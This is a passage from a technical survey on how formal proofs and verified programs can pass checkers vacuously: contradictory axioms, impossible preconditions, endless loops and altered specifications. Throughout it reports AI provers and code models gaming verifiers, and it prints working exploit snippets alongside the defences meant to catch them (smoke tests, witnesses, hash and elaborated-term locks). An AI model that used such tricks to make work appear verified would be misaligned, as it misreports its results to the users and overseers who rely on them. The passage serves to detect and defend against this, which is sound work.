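opaque libMax : List Int → Int
axiom libMax_mem (a : List Int) : libMax a ∈ a

theorem oops : False := by simpa using libMax_mem []
```

The axiom states that the maximum of a list is one of its elements. The empty list has no elements, so the axiom is false for it, and `oops` proves `False`.

### Local and global inconsistency

A contradiction in one method's precondition or one theorem's hypotheses makes only that result vacuous, because anyone who applies it must first prove the impossible premises. A contradiction among axioms has global effects. Any file that imports `libMax_mem` can use `oops` to prove any theorem, including theorems that have nothing to do with lists.

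Even then, a proof that never uses the faulty axiom remains sound. Dafny does not produce a finished proof to inspect, so it is harder than in Lean to tell which proofs relied on a contradiction and which merely could have. Tomb and Joshi found an inconsistency in Dafny's own background axioms that any Dafny program could reach.

ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems that the company DeepSeek released with its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, contains a global inconsistency that somebody introduced by accident. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, asked what quality control the new benchmark had gone through, and other users began posting faults. One problem concerns an additive function T on pairs of integers, with T(1, 0) = 3. The file contains these lines:

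```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

The `variable` line makes T a parameter of the axiom, so the axiom gives *every* additive function the value 3 at (1, 0). The zero function is additive, so the axiom implies 0 = 3, and a user named Eric Wieser derived `False` from it in one line. Making the condition a hypothesis of the theorem fixes this, because the theorem then applies only to functions with that value. Another user estimated that about a third of the benchmark's problems contained axioms. Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some problems through contradictory axioms, which would have inflated its score, but he gave no example from ProverBench.

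Local contradictions can also be hard to spot in Lean because variables declared earlier in a file can become hypotheses of a theorem without appearing in its text. In a later thread about AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) listed declaring inconsistent variables before the theorem among the simplest exploits, but said exploits had been rare so far.

### Contradictory statements in benchmarks

A prover exploited a contradiction in miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition problems. The problem `mathd_algebra_275` gives the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, as 1/5, and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The formal version writes the root as `11 ^ (1 / 4)`. Here `1 / 4` is a division of natural numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0, and 11 to the power 0 is 1. The hypothesis therefore reduces to 1 = 1/5. The conclusion reduces to 1 = 121/25, which is also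 false, so the theorem can be proved only from the contradictory hypothesis.

Thomas Zhu reported in the ProverBench thread that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had used `exfalso` to prove a theorem with a contradictory hypothesis, while Kimina Prover, another model, had not solved it. Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught DeepSeek's model to exploit faulty statements. One proof can't establish that. Simplifying the hypothesis with a standard tactic completes the proof, so a model that routinely simplifies its hypotheses would find the contradiction anyway.

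*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a subtler case from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word W whose shortest period is N. To state that N is the shortest, the formalisation required that no natural number N′ below N be a period of W. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. The problem's other hypotheses make N at least 3, so 0 is below N and the hypotheses contradict each other. A model's proof applied the condition to N′ = 0 and derived `False` without doing any of the combinatorics. The repair is to restrict the condition to 0 < N′ < N, and CombiBench's developers have since corrected the problem.

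Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all, with many duplicates between versions. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about risky constructs such as an unguarded division. They classify 398 as proven defects, meaning statements that are unprovable or vacuous. The 398 include more than contradictions. Half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, and the checker flags every added axiom whether or not it contradicts anything. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. The paper doesn't give a separate count of vacuous theorems among the remaining 120 or so.

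The researchers also did not measure how much vacuous theorems raise provers' scores. They tested two provers on 20 defective statements before and after correcting them, but all 20 had been unprovable, a defect that lowers scores. Neither prover solved any of the original statements. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

An impossible postcondition normally does no harm of this sort either, because no program can meet it. It becomes dangerous when the specification itself serves as a premise. CLEVER accepts a model's specification if the model proves it equivalent to a reference, in a theorem of this form, where f is a program, x an input, and P and Q are the two specifications:

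```
for every f:   (for every x, P(f, x))  <->  (for every x, Q(f, x))
```

Suppose P and Q each demand something impossible on at least one input. Then no program meets either specification, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, and it holds however much P and Q differ elsewhere. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports that Claude proved two equivalences of this kind on faulty CLEVER entries. The audit also found a common source of impossible requirements in 15 entries, where the reference has "and" but needs "implies". For `Sort`, that mistake would turn "if i is a valid index, then `b[i]` comes from `a`" into "i is a valid index and `b[i]` comes from `a`", for every natural number i, which no finite list satisfies. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* suggests comparing P and Q separately on each input, or requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

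### The zk.golf challenge

In *zk.golf*, Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026) announced a competition that had to guard against the same problem. Their firm, zkSecurity, audits *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that they ran a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The computation is expressed as a *circuit*, a system of equations that the prover must solve. Entrants, who may use AI agents, submit a circuit and a Lean proof that it meets a fixed interface. The interface consists of assumptions about the inputs and a specification, much like a precondition and a postcondition. The circuit with the fewest equations and variables wins.

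*Soundness* requires that the specification hold whenever the prover's values solve the equations. The simplest way to meet this requirement is a circuit whose only equation is 1 = 0. No values solve that equation, so the premise is always false and the circuit is sound for any specification. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen therefore also require *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can solve the equations, which rules out this circuit.

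However, completeness can only be required for inputs that meet the assumptions. If no input could meet them, the equation 1 = 0 would satisfy both requirements. Entrants from a group called QED Audit reportedly took over the leaderboard by making the premise of the required implications false. The report is second-hand and tentative, and doesn't specify which premise they made false or how. zkSecurity checks submissions with Comparator, but rechecking a proof wouldn't by itself expose such an entry, because a proof from a false premise is still valid.

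### Asking the verifier to prove false

Comparing the specification a person supplied with the one in the finished file stops a model from adding impossible preconditions. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training system that makes this comparison and catches any clause the model weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. The comparison can't help if the supplied specification was already contradictory, as in the benchmark cases.

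To look for the contradiction itself, one can ask the verifier to prove `false`, in what programmers call a *smoke test*:

```dafny
{
  assert false;
  b := [9, 7];
}
```

The proof of `assert false` should fail. If Dafny proves it at the start of the body, either the precondition or the background axioms are contradictory. Placing the assertion after a call tests the called routine's postcondition, and placing it inside a loop tests the invariant. Each assertion needs its own run because Dafny assumes an assertion holds when checking the code after it, even if the assertion failed. If one run included several, the later ones would all pass.

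*VerusEval* describes a check for generated Verus specifications in which Verus tries to prove that the precondition is equivalent to `false`. A successful proof shows that no input satisfies the precondition, but a failed or unfinished attempt doesn't show that some input does. A separate check tests whether the postcondition is always true. It doesn't assume the precondition, because an impossible precondition would make every postcondition appear trivial.

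Smoke tests raise false alarms because `false` is also provable at any point the program can never reach, and careful programmers often write branches for cases that should not occur. Proof coverage gives far fewer warnings.

Smoke tests also miss contradictions. With both checksum lemmas in the file, `assert false` at the start of `Sort` still fails, because Dafny applies a lemma only where the code calls it. The contradiction appears only after the code calls both lemmas with suitable arguments, which a tester is unlikely to guess. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker for vacuous theorems tries to refute the hypotheses with two standard Lean tactics. It catches the contradiction between `x < 0` and `x > 0`, but would probably miss the one in CombiBench, because finding it requires trying N′ = 0.

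### Negated goals and witnesses

Another test keeps the premises and negates the conclusion. If both versions of the theorem can be proved, the premises are contradictory. The false `Sort` with `requires |a| < 0` also verifies with `ensures !Sorted(b)`, and the hypothesis of `mathd_algebra_275` also implies that the answer is *not* 121/25. Only the conclusion should be negated, because the negation of the whole theorem is false when the premises are contradictory. Trying to prove that negation will find false theorems but not vacuous ones.

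Specifications can similarly be checked for whether any program can meet them. In its tests on the VERINA benchmark, *WybeCoder* let the agent prove that a specification was unsatisfiable instead of writing a program. The agent wasn't told which specifications were faulty, so it had to decide which of the two to attempt. This finds impossible postconditions but not impossible preconditions, because every program meets a specification that permits no inputs.

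All these tests look for a contradiction, and failing to find one proves nothing. A *witness* gives positive evidence. For a precondition, it is an input that satisfies it:

```dafny
method Witness() {
  var b := Sort([2, 1]);
}
```

Dafny accepts this method only if it can prove that `[2, 1]` meets the precondition of `Sort`. It rejects the call when the precondition is either `|a| < 0` or the faulty rule against duplicates. If the tester had chosen `Sort([])`, Dafny would have accepted the call under the faulty rule, so the witness should be an ordinary input that the user expects the routine to handle.

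Tools can search for contradictions and witnesses at the same time, but no procedure is certain to find one or the other. For example, a precondition can require that a polynomial equation have a solution in whole numbers. A 1970 result showed that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Ordinary programming exercises can raise questions of comparable difficulty. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* lists two CLEVER entries as infeasible because they depend on open conjectures in number theory, one about the Collatz sequence.

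For axioms, a witness is a *model*, a definition that makes them all true. To test the checksum lemmas, one would replace the external function with an ordinary Dafny function and try to prove both. Defining the checksum as the sum of the elements makes `IgnoresOrder` provable, but no definition satisfies both lemmas, so the attempt would eventually expose the conflict. If the author drops `NoCollisions`, the sum shows that the remaining axiom is consistent, but not that the library's checksum ignores order, which somebody still has to establish from its code or documentation.

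## Non-termination and partial correctness

Even when the axioms are consistent and the precondition is satisfiable, a program can still introduce `false` as a premise in its proof by never returning. Partial correctness covers only runs that finish, so a program that never finishes satisfies every postcondition.

### The loop rule and an endless loop

Hoare's rule for loops derives the triple below the line from the one above it:

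```
       {I and B} C {I}
-------------------------------
{I} while B do C {I and not B}
```

I is the invariant, C is the loop's body, and B is its *guard*, the condition the program tests before each pass. The loop stops only when the guard is false, so the rule adds "not B" to the invariant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Its invariant is that the sum so far, s, equals i(i + 1)/2. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariant becomes the formula for the whole sum.

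Now let the guard and the invariant both be `true`, and let the body be `skip`, which does nothing:

```
1.  {true and true} skip {true}                     skip changes nothing
2.  {true} while true do skip {true and not true}   loop rule
3.  {true} while true do skip {Q}                   false implies any Q
```

Every step is correct. Q can be the full postcondition of `Sort`, or even `false`, which no program that returns can meet. In Dafny:

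```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The `decreases *` lines turn off Dafny's termination check. The specification is complete and the file contains no unproved assumption, but the method is useless. Recursion gives the same result in one line, `b := Sort(a);`, because Dafny assumes the postcondition of `Sort` after every call, including recursive ones.

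A program can also run forever on only some inputs:

```dafny
  b := a;
  while !Sorted(b)
    decreases *
  { }
```

If somebody removes `ghost` from `Sorted` so that this compiles, the program returns ordered input unchanged and hangs on everything else. A smoke test that puts `assert false` after the loop exposes `while true`, but it misses this version because ordered inputs reach the assertion. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) describes a method from 2014 that could catch it by searching for a restricted set of inputs from which the program can never reach the point after the loop. The unordered sequences are such a set. Running the program on `[2, 1]` with a time limit would also reveal the problem, although a timeout alone can't distinguish an endless program from a slow one.

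### A measure that must fall

For total correctness, the rule needs a *measure*, an expression v whose value falls with every pass. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification*, a set of lecture slides, gives the extra condition, which combines with Hoare's rule as follows:

```
{I and B and v = x} C {I and v < x}      I and B implies v >= 0
---------------------------------------------------------------
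               {I} while B do C {I and not B}
```

Here v is an integer, and x is a new variable that records the value of v before the pass. Each pass must lower v, and v can't be negative when a pass begins, so a loop that starts with v = 10 makes at most 11 passes. For the outer loop of insertion sort, v is `|a| - n`, which falls by one each pass.

The derivation for the endless loop now fails at its first step. The rule requires `skip` to turn v = x into v < x, but `skip` changes nothing, so no measure works. Only the invariant `false` would satisfy the condition, and the resulting triple would then have the precondition `false`. The derivation for `while !Sorted(b)` fails for the same reason, since the loop body never changes `b`.

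*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) describes a machine-checked version of the step that turns Dafny code into formulas. This step checks a loop's termination measure while checking that the body preserves the invariant, and checks a recursive method's measure at each recursive call. One of the paper's examples is a method that returns 91 for every n up to 100 by calling itself on n + 11 and then on the result of that call. The second call passes the check only because the method's postcondition shows that the first call's result is larger than n. A proof of termination can therefore depend on what the program computes.

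### Circular lemmas

The one-line recursive `Sort` is useless, but the triple that Dafny proves about it is true. A lemma with the same structure would be unsound:

```dafny
lemma AlwaysSorted(s: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(s)
{
  AlwaysSorted(s);
}
```

If Dafny accepted this lemma, it would prove that `[2, 1]` is ordered. Unlike executable methods, lemmas are *ghost code*, which exists only for the proof and is erased by the compiler. Code after a call to a method that runs forever never executes, so it never relies on the false postcondition, but code after a lemma call does execute because the compiler has removed the call. A `Sort` consisting of `b := a; AlwaysSorted(b);` would pass verification and return its input unsorted.

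A recursive lemma is a proof by induction, and its call to itself is the induction hypothesis. Applying the hypothesis to a shorter sequence is valid, but applying it to the same sequence assumes what the lemma is supposed to prove. Dafny uses the measure to distinguish these cases, and it rejects `AlwaysSorted` because `s` does not get shorter.

Ghost functions can be circular too. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives an example, `bogus`, whose definition would imply `bogus(3) == bogus(3) + 1`, and therefore 0 = 1. Verus prevents this by requiring a measure for every recursive specification function. Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, checks only partial correctness by default but also requires measures for pure and ghost functions. However, it accepts `decreases _`, which assumes termination without proof and, on a ghost function, needs the same scrutiny as an axiom.

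### Defaults and switches

| Tool | Executable code by default | How to avoid the check | Can this admit a circular proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Must terminate | `decreases *` | No |
| Verus | Needs a measure | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | No |
| F* | Must terminate | The effect `Dv` | No |
| SPARK | Functions must terminate, procedures need not | Leave `Always_Terminates` off a procedure | Not through functions used in contracts |
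| Lean | Must terminate | `partial` | No |
| Rocq | Must terminate | `Unset Guard Checking` | Yes |

According to the *Specifications* chapter of Dafny's reference manual, `decreases *` is allowed on loops and compiled methods, but not on functions, ghost methods or lemmas. Any method that contains such a loop or calls such a method must also be declared `decreases *`. A `Sort` that loops forever must therefore have `decreases *` in its signature, and a method that must be proved to terminate can't call it.

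Another Dafny switch, `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination`, lets a class extend a trait from another module, although the Dafny FAQ explains that Dafny may then miss some non-termination. In the FAQ's example, a method in one module calls `bar` through the trait, and a class in another module implements `bar` by calling that method. The two methods can call each other forever without `decreases *` appearing anywhere.

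According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Verus began requiring `decreases` clauses by default in its autumn 2025 release. The researchers had a language model add the missing clauses and update some library names, after which about 6.9 million of the 7.7 million verified programs in their training data remained. The paper doesn't report how many of the others contained infinite loops.

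According to the Verus guide, the new check takes for granted that every called function terminates. A model could put the loop in a helper:

```rust
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn spin()
    ensures false,
{
    loop { }
}
```

If a `sort` function calls `spin()`, it meets its full postcondition without having the attribute itself. Someone reading only `sort` would miss this unless they noticed the postcondition of `spin`.

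An older edition of the guide to Creusot, another verifier for Rust, gives the example of a function whose only code is `while true {}`. Without a termination check, the function verifies against a postcondition that its result is 42. The attribute `terminates` makes Creusot reject the function, but in that edition the attribute also forbids all loops, so insertion sort would have to be rewritten with recursion.

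F* records possible non-termination in a function's type. A function with the effect `Dv`, for divergence, may run forever, and the type system stops lemmas and other total code from calling it. In SPARK, by contrast, GNATprove checks a procedure for termination only if the programmer requests it with the aspect `Always_Terminates`. A missing `Always_Terminates` is easier to overlook than an explicit mark such as `decreases *`.

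In Lean, a definition marked `partial` compiles normally, but the kernel sees only a constant of the right type with no usable definition. Nobody can prove `sort_spec` about such a `sort` by unfolding its code. Lean also requires evidence that the type has at least one member, so `partial` can't produce a proof of `False`. Rocq's switch has no such protection. With the guard check off, this definition passes:

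```coq
Fixpoint bad (n : nat) : False := bad n.
```

The term `bad 0` is then a proof of `False`, although Rocq still records `bad` as unchecked.

### Endless loops written by models

At least two papers report that models have used this loophole. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* prints a function that should return, for each position in a list, the largest number so far. The model had to prove existing code correct. It left the main loop without invariants and inserted this before the return:

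```rust
    loop {
        assert(true);
    }
```

Verus accepted the function. The paper doesn't report how often such loops occur. Its check for altered specifications would not catch this example, because the specification is unchanged. Comparing the executable code, as lynette does, would catch it. Verus now requires termination measures, so it rejects the loop as printed, but a filter also has to reject the attribute that turns this requirement off.

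In the other report, *AlphaVerus* (2024), Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck describe a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus and reuses accepted translations as examples for later attempts. When they removed its checks for trivial output, the system learned several tricks that satisfied the verifier. They list "allowing infinite loops" among these, again without a count.

### Servers, outside events and slow programs

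Some programs lack a termination proof for good reason. The Dafny tutorial uses `decreases *` on the method `hail`, which halves even numbers and replaces odd n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. Whether `hail` always terminates is the Collatz problem, which is still open.

A server is meant to run forever, so a postcondition on its main loop isn't useful. Its developers can instead prove that each request handler terminates with the right answer and that an invariant holds throughout. The invariant is a *safety* property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, but a server that does nothing is also safe. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens.

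Strelbytska and colleagues examined a public specification of a leader-election protocol that was safe only because it did nothing. Its main safety property was that no two nodes lead in the same term. An error in the specification required the next set of messages to equal two different sets at once. With three or more nodes, the system therefore could not leave its initial state, and the safety property held because no node ever became leader. The proving agent first gave a supposed ten-step counterexample to the property. A reviewing agent found that the first step was impossible, and the proving agent then proved the property. The specification also included a liveness property, that some node eventually becomes leader, which fails in every run with three or more nodes.

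Liveness proofs usually need a *fairness* assumption. Weak fairness means that an action which stays possible will eventually happen. The temporal-logic library that Strelbytska and colleagues used includes a proved rule by Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+. Under weak fairness for an action A, the rule concludes that P always leads to Q if three conditions hold:

- While P holds, every step of the system either preserves P or makes Q true.
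- Taking action A while P holds makes Q true.
- A is possible whenever P holds.

For a server, P could be "a request is waiting", Q "the server has answered it", and A the step that sends the answer. Fairness is then one of the result's assumptions, and a model allowed to add its own could assume the progress it was supposed to prove. When choosing test problems, Strelbytska and colleagues checked that the translated assumptions matched the original specification, but they acknowledge that it is still hard to decide when an additional assumption is fair.

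Models also do worse on liveness problems than on other types. Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models on ten problems of each of four types, translated in two ways. The models solved 58 of 110 liveness problems in one translation, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other types, and 62 compared with 75 to 78 in the other. Problem length did not explain the gap. The sample is small, and the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved every problem.

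Termination can also depend on outside events. Suppose `Sort` first reads its numbers from a network connection, and the sender never finishes. No measure inside the program can rule that out. Limiting the number of read attempts supplies a measure if each attempt has a timeout. The postcondition must then allow failure, for example by requiring an ordered rearrangement only if a flag `ok` is true. A program that always sets `ok` to false satisfies that postcondition, so the specification must also state when the program may fail.

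Finally, a program can terminate in theory but take too long to be useful. Sorting 20 elements by trying every permutation can require about 2.4 quintillion attempts, or 77 years at a billion per second. Verus' *Lexicographic decreases clauses* gives a more extreme example, the Ackermann function, which passes verification with the measure `decreases m, n`. Verus compares such pairs in dictionary order, so n may rise whenever m falls. The function's value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the recursion reaches it by adding one at a time, so no computer could finish.

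The verifier can derive `false` from an endless loop but not from a slow loop that terminates, so the permutation program still needs a real proof that its result is ordered. To rule out slow programs, the specification writer can count the program's steps in a ghost variable and limit the count in the postcondition.

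## Changing the statement that was to be proved

A limit on running time, like any other clause, helps only if it is still in the file that the verifier accepts. A model that can edit the specification can replace a hard claim with an easy one and prove that properly, without using an endless loop or a contradictory axiom.

A finished file *preserves the statement* if it proves the statement the user gave and every definition the statement uses keeps its original meaning. Checking this requires comparing the finished file with the original. A model can preserve a specification that was weak from the start, so preservation does not show that a specification is strong.

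### Ways to alter `Sort`

| Alteration | Example | A useless program that then passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening or deleting a postcondition | The rearrangement clause disappears | Return an empty sequence |
| Moving a postcondition into the precondition | The input must already be ordered | Return the input |
| Proving an easier theorem under the same name | `sort_spec` now covers only the length of the output | Return the input |
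| Changing a definition, type or notation that the statement uses | The element type shrinks until 0 is its only value | Return the input |
| Proving a special case and reporting the general one | The proof covers lists of at most one element, and the summary reads "`sort` is verified" | Return the input |

The precondition of a Dafny method can mention only the method's inputs, so the clause `Sorted(b)` can't move there as it stands. A model can write the same condition about `a` instead:

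```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := a;
}
```

Both `ensures` clauses are still there, so checking only the postconditions reveals no change. The verification condition is the same one that `assume Sorted(b)` produced earlier. The file contains no escape hatch and the precondition is satisfiable, so neither a source filter nor a search for contradictions detects the change. The witness call `Sort([2, 1])` would expose it.

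### A theorem that keeps its text

In Lean, the theorem itself can stay the same, character for character. Suppose a user supplies this definition and statement, and asks a model for `sort` and the proof:

```lean
def Sorted (l : List Int) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
    Sorted (sort a) ∧ (sort a).Perm a := ...
```

The model returns this:

```lean
def Sorted (l : List Int) : Prop := ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ x
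def sort (a : List Int) : List Int := a

theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
    Sorted (sort a) ∧ (sort a).Perm a :=
  ⟨fun x _ => Int.le_refl x, List.Perm.refl a⟩
```

Under the new definition, a list is "sorted" if each element is less than or equal to itself, which is true of every list. The proof is complete, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

Even the definition of `Sorted` can keep its text. Lean finds the meaning of `≤` for a given type by looking up a declaration called an *instance*, and it tries the most recent ones first. If the model puts the following line above the original definition, `≤` holds between any two integers in the code below it, and every list is sorted again:

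```lean
local instance : LE Int := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

### Drift in a long project

A statement can also change gradually without anyone intending it. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) audited their own proof about a controller that pumps water through two connected tanks. They started with nine Isabelle files and ten unfinished proofs, and used ChatGPT to suggest ways to finish the proofs. The project grew to 16 files, which Isabelle accepted without `sorry`, added axioms or oracles. But 16 of the 100 declarations in the original outline had materially changed.

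Some of these changes were necessary, such as giving a meaning to a placeholder, but others altered the result. The main theorem was supposed to derive four requirements: the tanks never overflow, the water settles near its target level within a bounded time, it stays there, and the system behaves acceptably enough of the time. The final version, still called `closed_loop_meets_requirements`, derived only the first and assumed the other three. The overflow requirement had also changed from "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", so a monitor based on it would report a completely full tank as safe.

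Woodcock and colleagues call this *theory drift*, in which edits that were each accepted together change the task. They classified the changes themselves, without independent review. To prevent drift, they accept an edit only if Isabelle accepts the result and a separate checker finds that the edit stayed within permitted regions. In a control test, they weakened the target theorem to a trivial statement, and Isabelle accepted the file but the checker rejected it.

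They then rebuilt the proof under this rule. The new main theorem no longer assumes the three requirements, but it does assume that the system's behaviour over time satisfies a predicate whose clauses include strict safety and uniform tracking. Nobody has yet proved that the controller's actual runs satisfy this predicate, and Woodcock and colleagues record that proof as a separate, named obligation. The checker can't detect an unreasonable predicate of this kind, because it checks only where the edits are.

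### Specification changes in Verus training data

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (February 2026) describes alterations made by models generating training data. A model wrote Rust programs with specifications and proofs, and the researchers kept those that Verus accepted and fine-tuned the next model on them. Over two rounds, the models produced 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million remained after deduplication.

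Changed specifications are the most common pattern, according to the paper's appendix on cheating, which gives no counts. In its example of an added assumption, a function should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold, and the model put an `assume` of exactly that claim before the return.

In the example of a changed specification, a lemma should prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below `bound` is finite and has `bound` elements. The model deleted the keyword `ensures`, so these two conclusions joined the assumptions listed under `requires`. Verus then had to prove only a few assertions in the body, which repeated the new assumptions. The conclusions could move unchanged because they mention only the lemma's parameters, unlike `Sorted(b)`, which mentions a result.

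The prompt for writing proofs forbids changes to the specification "under any circumstances". The prompt for repairing a failed proof, which passes on Verus' error messages, doesn't include this rule. In any case, the researchers enforced it with a *tree-hash comparison*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and different data almost always give different hashes. The comparison works as follows:

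1. A parser turns the program given to the model and the program it returned into syntax trees.
2. Each leaf of a tree, such as a name or an operator, gets the hash of its text.
3. Each larger node gets the hash of its type, combined with the hashes of its children. The hash at the top of a specification therefore depends on everything in it.
4. For each function in the original program, the script looks for a function of the same name in the returned program. If there is none, it rejects the output.
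5. It compares the hashes of the two functions' specifications and rejects the output if they differ.

In the lemma about sets, the two conclusions are now in a different kind of clause, so the hashes differ even though the conclusions have not changed. The model may still add helper lemmas, because the loop runs only over functions in the original program.

Sometimes the models also wrote the original program, first without the proof and then with it. In those cases, the comparison can ensure only that the second version keeps the first version's specification, which may itself be trivial.

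According to the appendix, smaller models were especially prone to cheating, and without the filter a model would "cheat more and more". This is plausible because each accepted cheat would become a training example for the next generator. The paper doesn't report a training run without the filter, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Why comparing text is both too strict and too lax

A tree hash ignores spacing but still depends on how a specification is written. If a model renames the variable in `forall|i: int|` to `k` throughout the clause, the meaning stays the same but the hash changes. Harmless edits like this are common. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Patel (2025) asked how to tell whether a theorem had been "slightly perturbed" in a solution that compiled cleanly. In his example, Claude Code had rearranged some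 of the file's contents and added lemmas, so the solution differed from the original in many places that didn't matter.

The same comparison can miss a real change. If the specification of `sort` contains `sorted(b@)`, the published algorithm hashes the name `sorted` but not its definition. A model could therefore redefine `sorted` and pass, unless the implementation treats the body of a specification function as part of that function's specification. The algorithm also compares only functions, so it would miss a changed type definition.

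*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) gives examples of both errors from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. One edit rewrote statements in a shorter notation, which changed their text but not their meaning. Another replaced `open Classical in` with `open scoped Classical in` above a definition. The definition's text stayed the same, but Lean now used a different instance to decide an if-then-else condition in it. The definition occurs in the statements of 26 theorems, and a line-by-line comparison shows no change in any of them.

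### Comparing elaborated terms

The elaborator has already worked out what each notation, name and instance refers to, so a tool can compare its output instead of the source. ProofPatch does this to keep track of human reviews. A reviewer approves a Lean statement, and the tool asks for a new review if the elaborated statement or a definition beneath it changes. It first removes details such as the names of bound variables, then computes a fingerprint for each declaration d:

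```
R(d) = H( F(d), { (u, R(u)) : u in D(d) } )
```

H is a hash function. F(d) is the fingerprint of d's own elaborated statement, plus that of its body if d is a definition. D(d) is the set of declarations in the project that d refers to, excluding those that appear only in a proof. D(`sort_spec`) contains `Sorted` and `sort`. If somebody redefines `Sorted`, both R(`Sorted`) and R(`sort_spec`) change. Library definitions such as `List.Pairwise` are outside the project, so ProofPatch pins the library version.

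This fingerprint is too sensitive for a task in which the model has to write `sort`, because every solution would change it. ProofPatch also lets users lock individual declarations, so a user could lock the statement of `sort_spec` and the definition of `Sorted`, and leave the body of `sort` open. The false `Sorted` would then violate a lock. So would the local instance, because the elaborated definition of `Sorted` would refer to a different instance.

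Che and colleagues compared this method with several text comparisons on 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions. They assumed a reviewer had approved every theorem in the earlier versions, for a total of 12,898 approvals.

| What the method compares | Sent back for review | Needlessly | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem's text | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Also the text of every definition that it names, directly or indirectly | 308 | 237 | 47 |
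| Also surrounding commands such as `open` and `variable` | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Elaborated terms | 118 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the researchers' definition of a change as a difference in the elaborated terms that the tool compares. The other rows are more informative, and show that text comparison missed few changes only when it sent back more than 15 times as many approvals as necessary.

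Elaborated terms also contain details that don't matter. In an early version of ProofPatch, two edits that only removed an import set off 110 lock violations. In Patel's thread, another user pointed out that identical source text in different files can elaborate to terms with different internal names. A strict comparison may then reject a correct solution.

ProofPatch reduces such false alarms by having the kernel check whether the old and new terms are *definitionally equal*, meaning that unfolding definitions and computing is enough to show they are the same. For example, Lean defines `x > y` as `y < x`, so replacing one with the other passes. But `(sort a).Perm a` and `a.Perm (sort a)` are not definitionally equal, although each can be proved from the other. ProofPatch would therefore report a change, and a person would have to judge it. The edit to `open Classical` was of this kind. The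 new definition was provably equal to the old one, so the 26 theorems still expressed the same facts.

Che and colleagues also tested their locks against an agent. They altered 50 theorems, mostly making them false, locked the altered statements and asked Qwen3.5-122B to prove them. In 100 runs with the standard prompt, the model returned the file unchanged 78 times. It changed a locked statement once, by restoring a hypothesis the researchers had removed, and ProofPatch rejected the file. The edit made the theorem true again, so it may well have been what a user would want. But a model that finds a faulty statement should report the fault and leave the correction to the user, since a script can't distinguish a repair from a convenient weakening.

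Other projects also compare statements after elaboration. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes agents that turn mathematical papers into Lean. Before an agent starts, the system records a hash of every existing statement, using the kernel's version of each declaration. If a hash has changed when the agent stops, a reviewing agent rejects the work and tells the first agent to restore the original. The paper explains that auditing the source is not enough because Lean code can generate or transform other code. Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, compare the elaborated statements in a problem file with those in its solution.

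All of this assumes that both versions use the same libraries. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark scored with Comparator, supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its automatic checks confirm that each problem statement compiles with both, but not that it means the same thing in both.

### Incomplete formalisation and misreporting

Checking whether a statement was changed requires an original formal statement to compare it with. Often there is only an informal claim, and if the Lean code doesn't prove that claim, it doesn't necessarily mean that a statement was changed.

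In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, counted 290 results with such code. For around 38 of them (about 13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls impressive but not the headline result.

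OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company said that it had formalised many of the proofs and would add more. The 38 cases are therefore *incomplete formalisation*, in which the code proves part of what the paper claims and nobody has said that it proves more. They would count as alterations only if somebody had set the main theorem as a formal goal and the model had replaced it.

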